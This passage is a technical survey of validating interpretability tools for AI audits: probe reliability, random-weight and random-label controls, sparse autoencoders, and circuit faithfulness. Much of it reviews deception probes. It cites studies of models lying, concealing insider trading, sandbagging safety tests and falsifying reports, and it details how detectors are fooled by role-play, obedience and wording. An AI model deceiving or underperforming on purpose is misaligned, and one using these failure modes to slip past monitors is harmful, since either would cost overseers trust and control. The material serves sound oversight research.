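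If a probe has reliability 0.5 and the measure it is compared with has reliability 0.8, noise limits their expected correlation to about 0.63, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.45 might dismiss the probe, but dividing by 0.63 gives an estimate of 0.71 for the correlation between the consistent parts of the two scores, so the idea behind the probe may be sound. The auditor still has to work with the noisy score, however, and the correction is only as accurate as the two reliability estimates. Reducing the noise is better. The average of k measurements with independent errors has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one measurement, so averaging four runs of the probe would raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the limit on the correlation from 0.63 to 0.8.

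Averaging does not reduce errors that every run shares. If emotional language raises both the probe's scores and the human ratings, their errors are no longer independent, and the observed correlation can exceed the supposed ceiling. Krippendorff's alpha for rankings also differs from the reliability in this formula, so researchers should not put Tomsett's 0.48 straight into it. They should estimate the reliability of both the instrument and its criterion before validation starts. Otherwise, a weak correlation could mean that the probe measures the wrong thing, that its scores are noisy, or that the human ratings are noisy.

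### Randomising a model's weights

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, where saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

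The best-known demonstration is by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a saliency map for a photograph using a trained image classifier, then replaced the learned weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again. They continued towards the input in 17 steps until no learned weights remained, comparing each new map with the original. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially.

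Maps from plain gradients did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed and looked very much like the output of an edge detector, so they can't help anyone debug a model, however convincing they look.

Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as an image fades in from a blank, a bird's outline stayed visible after several steps of randomisation. Each value also has a sign, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the answer. But the signs lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, which someone comparing the pictures by eye would have missed.

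Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the pen strokes in a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although this network had learned no real connection between shapes and labels.

Critics disputed how much the weight test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. In many photographs the main object is the only thing worth marking, so maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike. The paper instead used images containing two objects and trained networks to classify by only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test on this task, marking the relevant object for the trained networks and giving visibly different maps for a random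 network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomisation test to rank methods. The usual similarity score is near its lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that outputs pure noise does extremely well. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure, and many networks have connections that carry signals around a randomised layer. In one such network, the class scores after randomising a layer remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should stay similar too. When the researchers blurred the regions each map marked as important, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at finding regions that mattered to the output.

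Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass, which seems right. Their point about surviving layers mostly stops applying once every layer is random, so a map that still doesn't change needs a good explanation. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new saliency method and reported low similarity after randomisation.

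### Giving probes random labels

A probe may have learned the task by itself. A flexible enough classifier with enough examples can memorise almost any labels, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the probed model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so every "dog" might be tagged as a preposition and every "run" as an adjective. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They trained the same kind of probe on both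 tasks and calculated its selectivity by subtracting its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking it barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably help.

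Selectivity also changed what Hewitt and Liang could conclude about the model. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on activations from an untrained network, so accuracy alone suggests that training added very little. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. They infer that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network, while on the second layer it had to use something the model had learned.

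*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises the random-tag control. Under random tags, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real language, and the ideal solver is a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which avoids tuning a probe for selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that puts the question to a language model through a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe rather than from the model's representations.

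High selectivity is weaker evidence than the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* claims. The survey still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes and says a high value shows that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The earlier truth probe, which had really learned to detect short sentences, would also appear highly selective, because random labels have nothing to do with length and it would do badly on the control task. If no sentence appears in both the training and test sets, memorising random labels cannot help on the test, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance accuracy. The control is informative only when the researcher randomises labels over something that recurs, as words do, and that the probe might exploit.

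*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example of testing probes against controls. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that detects only position should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control on AUC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. An auditor could likewise shuffle a deception probe's labels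 within each topic or scenario.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well people or language models can label its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good labels show that the features come from the model's training. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In one, they replaced every set of weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In another, they kept the learned vectors for individual tokens and randomised the rest. They also used the models from before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that there was nothing consistent to label.

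Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from trained and random versions of models of different sizes, and from a noise control, and sampled 100 features from each. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, the AUCs of the random versions overlapped with that of the trained version, while the noise control's AUC was near 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

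Features from random models, however, mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. A label such as "the word *river*" can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. Labelling scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and earlier work had found a clear difference in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

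Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the common features, which matters for audits because the features an auditor cares about may be active very rarely.

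One experiment on real language models compared normal autoencoders with versions whose dictionary directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training, and explained 79% of the variance, against 85%. However, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, and the part that decides when a feature is active could train freely, so the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. With completely fixed random directions, the variance explained fell to 58%, and scores for editing facts in the model fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck, and accuracy at detecting a concept from the single best feature barely changed. At one setting, it was 0.70 for both fixed directions and normal training.

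The fixed versions are the better null, and they show that only some metrics can detect learning. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and both teams recommend using random baselines routinely. For an auditor, a dictionary's average score matters less than whether the feature she relies on does better than the best feature from a random dictionary.

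### A short protocol

Before running these checks, the auditor should fix the claim, the score and the amount of variation she can tolerate. She can then change one thing at a time:

| What to vary | How | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Retrain the probe, autoencoder or oracle at least five times, and repeat any random sampling | Different runs flag different transcripts, or a key feature appears in only one run |
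| Prompts | Reword the oracle's question, reverse the order of its options and paraphrase the test scenarios | The verdict follows the wording |
| Data splits | Hold out whole topics or scenarios, not just random examples | Performance falls to guessing on the held-out topics |
| Settings | Change the layer, the token positions, the judge model and the flagging threshold within reasonable ranges | The order of the models or transcripts reverses |
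| Null version | Shuffle labels within topics, randomise the weights, or use random features | The real score lies within the range of the null scores |

Auditors also need to repeat the null comparison. If an auditor runs 20 null versions, the real score has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of beating them all by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several nulls require no more than one extra pass through the model, and that researchers can reuse stored activations when they resample the data. Retraining a large autoencoder takes much more computation, so an auditor may have to use fewer seeds and report that limit.

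A probe can score above chance even on a random network, so an above-chance score is not enough. The auditor should report the gap between the real score and the null scores, and how much that gap varies across seeds and splits. If a tool fails, she can narrow the claim, average more runs or drop the tool as evidence. She can still use it to choose which transcripts to read.

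## Testing whether methods agree on a property and separate it from others

An instrument that gives repeatable scores and outperforms its null version is responding to something in the model, but that may not be the property it is meant to measure. A deception probe, for example, could respond to role-play instead of deception on every seed and data split. Detecting this error requires both convergent and discriminant evidence, which Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix presents in one table.

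### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose an auditor has several hundred transcripts from one model. She scores each transcript for deception and role-play, using a probe and a sparse-autoencoder feature for each trait, so every transcript gets four scores. The table uses invented numbers to show how the scores correlate across transcripts, with each score's reliability in brackets.

| | Probe: deception | Probe: role-play | Feature: deception | Feature: role-play |
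|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: deception | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe: role-play | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Feature: deception | 0.55 | 0.28 | (0.80) | |
| Feature: role-play | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading such a table:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.55 for deception and 0.60 for role-play.
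2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.30 and 0.28 here.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The probe breaks this rule, because its deception and role-play scores correlate at 0.70.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. Checking this takes at least three traits, so the auditor would have to add one, such as honest error.

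*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, also lists the expectation that reliabilities will be the highest values in the table, as they are here.

The deception probe's score therefore correlates more strongly with the role-play probe's score than with another measure of deception. Noise doesn't explain this, since correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two deception measures from 0.55 to 0.65 and the correlation between the two probes from 0.70 to 0.79. The fact that deception and role-play may often occur in the same transcripts also explains little, because the two traits would then correlate strongly across methods, and that correlation is only about 0.3. Most of the remaining 0.4 probably comes from something the two probes share, such as training examples in which the instructions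 told the model to pretend. Psychologists call this method variance. The auditor shouldn't report the probe's score as a measure of deception, but she could retrain the probe with honest role-play among its examples and recalculate the correlations in the table.

Real probes can correlate even more strongly. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe for each of 16 kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at about 0.85. To show that the forgery probe measures forgery in particular, a second method of measuring forgery would have to agree with it more closely than the other five probes do. Probes for jokes, role-play and other harmless behaviours formed a separate cluster, which gives more support to a broad claim about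 deception.

The choice of cases also limits what the auditor can conclude. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's rules to 56 benchmarks and compares how the benchmarks rank different models. The auditor's table compares transcripts from a single model, so it can't support conclusions about differences between models.

### Agreement beyond chance

Correlations suit scores, but circuit analysis gives a list of components. Suppose two methods each pick 26 of a model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, as the circuit for some task. They have 18 heads in common. The methods then agree about 128 heads, the 18 that both include and the 110 that both leave out, which is 89% of the total. Most of that agreement is about heads that neither method picked. Two methods choosing 26 heads at random would be expected to agree on

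(26/144)² + (118/144)² ≈ 0.70

of the heads. Cohen's kappa removes this expected agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.889 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.62

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* counts any kappa above 0.6 as substantial. Mechanistic Validity also recommends a second statistic, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one, and requires more than 0.6 for strong agreement. In this example that ratio is 18/34, or 0.53, so the lists meet the standard for kappa but not the one for this ratio. An auditor should therefore choose the statistic before seeing the lists.

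Circuits need a discriminant comparison too. Many tasks depend on the same general-purpose attention heads, and two methods could agree simply because both find those heads. Mechanistic Validity proposes comparing circuits for different tasks. For example, two methods' circuits for completing a sentence with the right name should overlap more than one method's circuit for that task overlaps with its circuit for comparing years.

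### Saliency methods that disagree

People who use saliency methods often run several on the same prediction and find that the results conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on news text, photographs and tables of personal data. Four of the methods use gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input many times and estimate each feature's contribution from the changes in the output.

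On news text, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions, and their rankings correlated at 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings correlated at 0.001.

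Chance alone would produce 71% agreement, on average, about the five most important features in COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants. The dataset has just seven features, so two random choices of five have 3.6 in common on average. This could explain why the methods seemed to do better on COMPAS when the researchers asked only which five features mattered most.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model's output is 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives 2 and 10, so b ranks first. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the product measures how much each input contributed to this particular output. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split on the tabular data. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and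 gradient-times-input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the input's value, so the agreement within each pair comes partly from shared arithmetic and adds little evidence that either method is right.

Krishna and colleagues showed a second group of practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that their explanations agree to an adjustable degree. Such networks may be easier to work with, but once training has rewarded agreement between two explanations, their agreement is no longer evidence that they are correct.

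### Whether deception probes work in new settings

A deception probe is trained on one kind of lie, but an auditor wants to use it on others. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a much-copied deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it to distinguish between the same factual statements placed after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after one to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests, although it also flagged some honest answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Apollo also tried sparse-autoencoder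 features and differences between average activations, and that the standard logistic probe was best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. That comparison is fairly easy, because unrelated transcripts differ in topic as well as honesty.

Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 on a game whose instructions told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions about known facts that put the model under pressure to lie. When they trained a separate probe on each dataset, nine of the ten scored at least 0.993. This suggests the activations contained enough information to separate the answers, though a probe trained and tested on one dataset can also learn that dataset's quirks.

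Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affected AUC. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie. The result would be the same if the probes instead detected which instruction the model had received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports this second explanation. In one of its controls, the response inserted after the instruction gave no answer, so it could not be a lie, but probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

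In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, ethical judgements and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, including those about fiction. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its original answer to please a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly when the instructions asked for dishonest statements, so that a true statement was the unexpected one. A probe trained on that last dataset scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, mostly ranking false statements above true ones.

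Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception that worries a developer. Choosing the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they made the choice after seeing the results. On new synthetic data, the probe matched to the type of deception was among the best three for only 8 of 16 types. Ying and colleagues instead trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it worked well on every one. They argue that a general signal for truth exists and that probes trained on narrow data fail to isolate it. Broad training seems the better starting point for an auditor, who may not know which kind of deception to expect, but she still has to test the probe on a kind of lie absent from its training data.

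### Separating lies from role-play, obedience and wording

Researchers have to decide whether role-play counts as lying before they can test whether a probe confuses the two. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, which the benchmark's rules would label dishonest. But the model also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, so it may have been writing fiction rather than lying.

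A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. In the benchmark's scenarios, by contrast, models almost always stopped role-playing when invited to. They suggest that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its false answer honest. A similar doubt applies to the insider-trading test behind one of Apollo's high scores, because its instructions give the model an elaborate role as a trading bot. If researchers have mislabeled the transcripts, a high AUC shows only that the probe matches their labels.

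von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the matter by definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character, because users see the same false content either way. On this definition a lie probe should flag a false statement made in character. A probe meant to detect an intention to mislead should not, so the auditor has to state which of the two she is claiming to measure.

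Von Klinski and colleagues used 8,916 responses from three models, which either played one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, or answered as themselves. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes from earlier work separated true from false answers well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. They therefore put both answers after the same character prompt. The AUC of Apollo's instruction-based probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUCs of two other probes hardly changed. One of these two had been trained on pairs of true and false answers to identical prompts.

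Another of their tests checked whether probes could distinguish truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answers above the correct ones, with AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956 here but ranked true and false answers backwards on other tests. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and 1.000 on the obedience test. The character-prompt result is more informative, because they had designed the training data to stop the probe from confusing truth with obedience. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer Google model,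 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known confusions but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

A probe may also detect wording rather than lying. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on these lies for Llama 3.3 70B. Checking whether the reply denied knowledge, without using activations, scored 0.916. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 on this dataset might therefore have learned only to recognize denials.

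To remove that clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested directions in activation space calculated from the difference between deceptive and honest characters. On two of the four models, the main versions did no better than random directions. They also built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, adding the same scripted denial after each. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. The test controls the words of the reply but not the question, so a difference in topic could still have helped separate them.

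In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got a much stronger result with a probe trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts. Two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the probe separated their denials with an AUC of 0.995. The models' different training may have left other differences in their activations, but the probe could not have relied on wording.

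A probe can also detect deception in a text without measuring anything inside the model that wrote it. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports reached an AUC of 0.979 on tasks carried out by Gemini, using activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. GLM had not falsified anything, so the probe must have used signs of falsification that GLM could pick up from the text. Such a probe may be a useful monitor, but its score is not evidence about Gemini's internal state. Despite the high AUC, the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsified cases at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns.

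### When agreement misleads

The obedience test shows how several probes can agree and all be wrong. An auditor who ran three of the earlier probes on a model that lied while following its instructions could find that all three classified the answer as honest. Two of those probes were trained on the same factual statements and nearly the same instructions, so their agreement would provide little more evidence than a single result. Probes trained on different data failed in the same way, perhaps because truthfulness and obedience go together in most training examples.

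Mechanistic Validity describes two ways for methods to agree without supporting each other. They may share an assumption, as two gradient methods do, or one may use the other's output, as when a researcher finds a circuit with one technique and tries to confirm it with another that examines only the components already found. Agreement is evidence only if the methods differ in whatever could produce the suspected error. For example, if the model's answer may reflect obedience to an instruction, researchers can repeat the question without the instruction, whereas training a second probe with a new random seed would not address the problem.

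Two methods may disagree because a feature is mislabelled. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) found that sparse-autoencoder features automatically labelled "deception" were rarely active when models lied strategically in a game. In a separate insider-trading test, patterns across unlabelled features did separate deceptive from compliant responses. These preliminary results suggest that the labels may have been at fault. If a probe flagged a transcript and a feature labelled "deception" did not, the auditor would have to check the label before concluding that the probe was wrong.

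She can also check whether an instrument adds information beyond a simpler explanation. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend this check for measures built from numerical representations of text, which mix the intended property with topic and style. On Liars' Bench, she would predict lies from the wording alone, then add the probe's score and see whether the predictions improve.

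### Testing separation with only one measure

Often an auditor has only one probe and no second method, so she cannot fill in the matrix. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test for this situation. It checks whether a score predicts the intended outcome better than an outcome it should not be measuring, an approach known as differential prediction. Coston designed it for algorithms that make predictions about people, but it would work for a deception probe if each transcript had two labels, one for whether the model lied and one for whether it was role-playing. The auditor would proceed as follows:

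1. On one part of the data, fit a curve that turns the probe's score into a probability of lying, and another that turns the same score into a probability of role-play.
2. On fresh transcripts, calculate a loss for each label. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so confident mistakes cost most.
3. For each transcript, subtract the lying loss from the role-play loss.
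4. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of their signs and relative sizes.

Suppose a transcript contains a lie but no role-play, and the curves give probabilities of 0.8 for lying and 0.6 for role-play. The loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for lying and −ln(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.92 for role-play. The difference of about 0.7 favours the claim that the probe measures lying. If the differences are reliably positive over many transcripts, the probe passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the probe may be tracking role-play or the sample may be too small.

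Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission scores and earlier grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, race was the best-predicted outcome, ahead of grades and passing the bar exam. Coston stresses the first step because without it the model would have appeared to pass for race too.

That step causes a problem when one outcome is much more common than the other. In Coston's data, 93% of the students were white, while half had first-year grades above the median. After calibration, a score containing no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white, for an average loss of 0.25, and a 50% chance of good grades, for an average loss of 0.69. The test would then suggest that this useless score predicted race better than grades. A second version of the model, trained to conceal race, also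 failed the test, although its predictions correlated with race at only 0.10. Other evidence supports the concern about the original model. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades.

An auditor can avoid the problem by collecting equal numbers of four kinds of transcript: lies told in character, lies told out of character, honest statements in character and honest statements out of character. Lying and role-play are then uncorrelated in the data. Passing this test would show only that the probe separates lying from role-play. The auditor would need further tests for obedience, topic and honest error, each with its own balanced set, and a stricter significance threshold, because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

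## Testing claims about circuits by intervention

A probe may separate lying from role-play perfectly and still detect information that the model never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. A circuit claim is stronger than what a probe's score can show, because it identifies the components that produce a behaviour. To support such a claim, researchers have to change those components and observe what happens to the output.

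### Ablation and patching

A researcher tests whether a component is necessary by ablating it (replacing its output with an uninformative value) and checking whether the model then fails the task. She tests whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still succeeds.

Activation patching tests what information a component carries. It takes three runs of the model, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and then on a version in which Mary gives the drink, saving the activations each time. In the third run, the researcher uses the first prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the one from the second run. If the model now answers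 "John", that component carried information about who gave the drink.

The replacement value in an ablation affects what the test measures. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may rely on a component's average output, so zeroing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. A researcher can instead use the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name comes next but removes which name it is.

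Even a large effect from intervening on a component doesn't show what that component does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted downstream regions. Ablating part of a network can likewise disrupt the parts that take input from it.

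### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. For the task with Mary and John, researchers usually calculate it from the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's average logit difference) / (full model's average logit difference)

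Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so faithfulness calculated from the averages is 100%, even though the circuit is too weak on the first prompt and twice as strong as the model on the second. Averaging the per-prompt percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

Other researchers compare the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word with the model's. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) scores a circuit by f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's, and KL_cut is the same distance after cutting every connection. A circuit that matches the model's probabilities exactly scores 1, and one with no connections scores 0.

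A high score means little if most circuits of the same size would achieve it. For each of seven tasks it had not trained on, Khadka's method kept between 480 and 1,175 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Random sets of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use a stricter comparison. They build 100 random circuits out of complete paths from input to output and test whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. They can then enlarge the random circuits to see how large they can get while the proposed circuit still passes this test.

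### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from work on the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for identifying the indirect object. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information to "name mover" heads, which therefore attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

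"Interpretability in the Wild" identified a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The paper worked backwards from the output, patching one path at a time to find which attention heads affected the answer and then which heads affected those. It also tested the proposed roles directly. When a name was fed through the weights of a name mover, a head thought to copy names to the output, that name was among the five top-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the full model, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. With every head outside the circuit ablated, this difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of it.

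The circuit did less well on completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. The circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. One reason was redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying.

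Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that mentioned John again lowered it to 0.4%. For an auditor, this may be the most useful result in the paper, because it concerns inputs that played no part in finding the circuit. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

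### Later tests of the same circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the circuit's faithfulness with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described specific connections between heads but had tested whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, rather than with an average, lowered the scores. Results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

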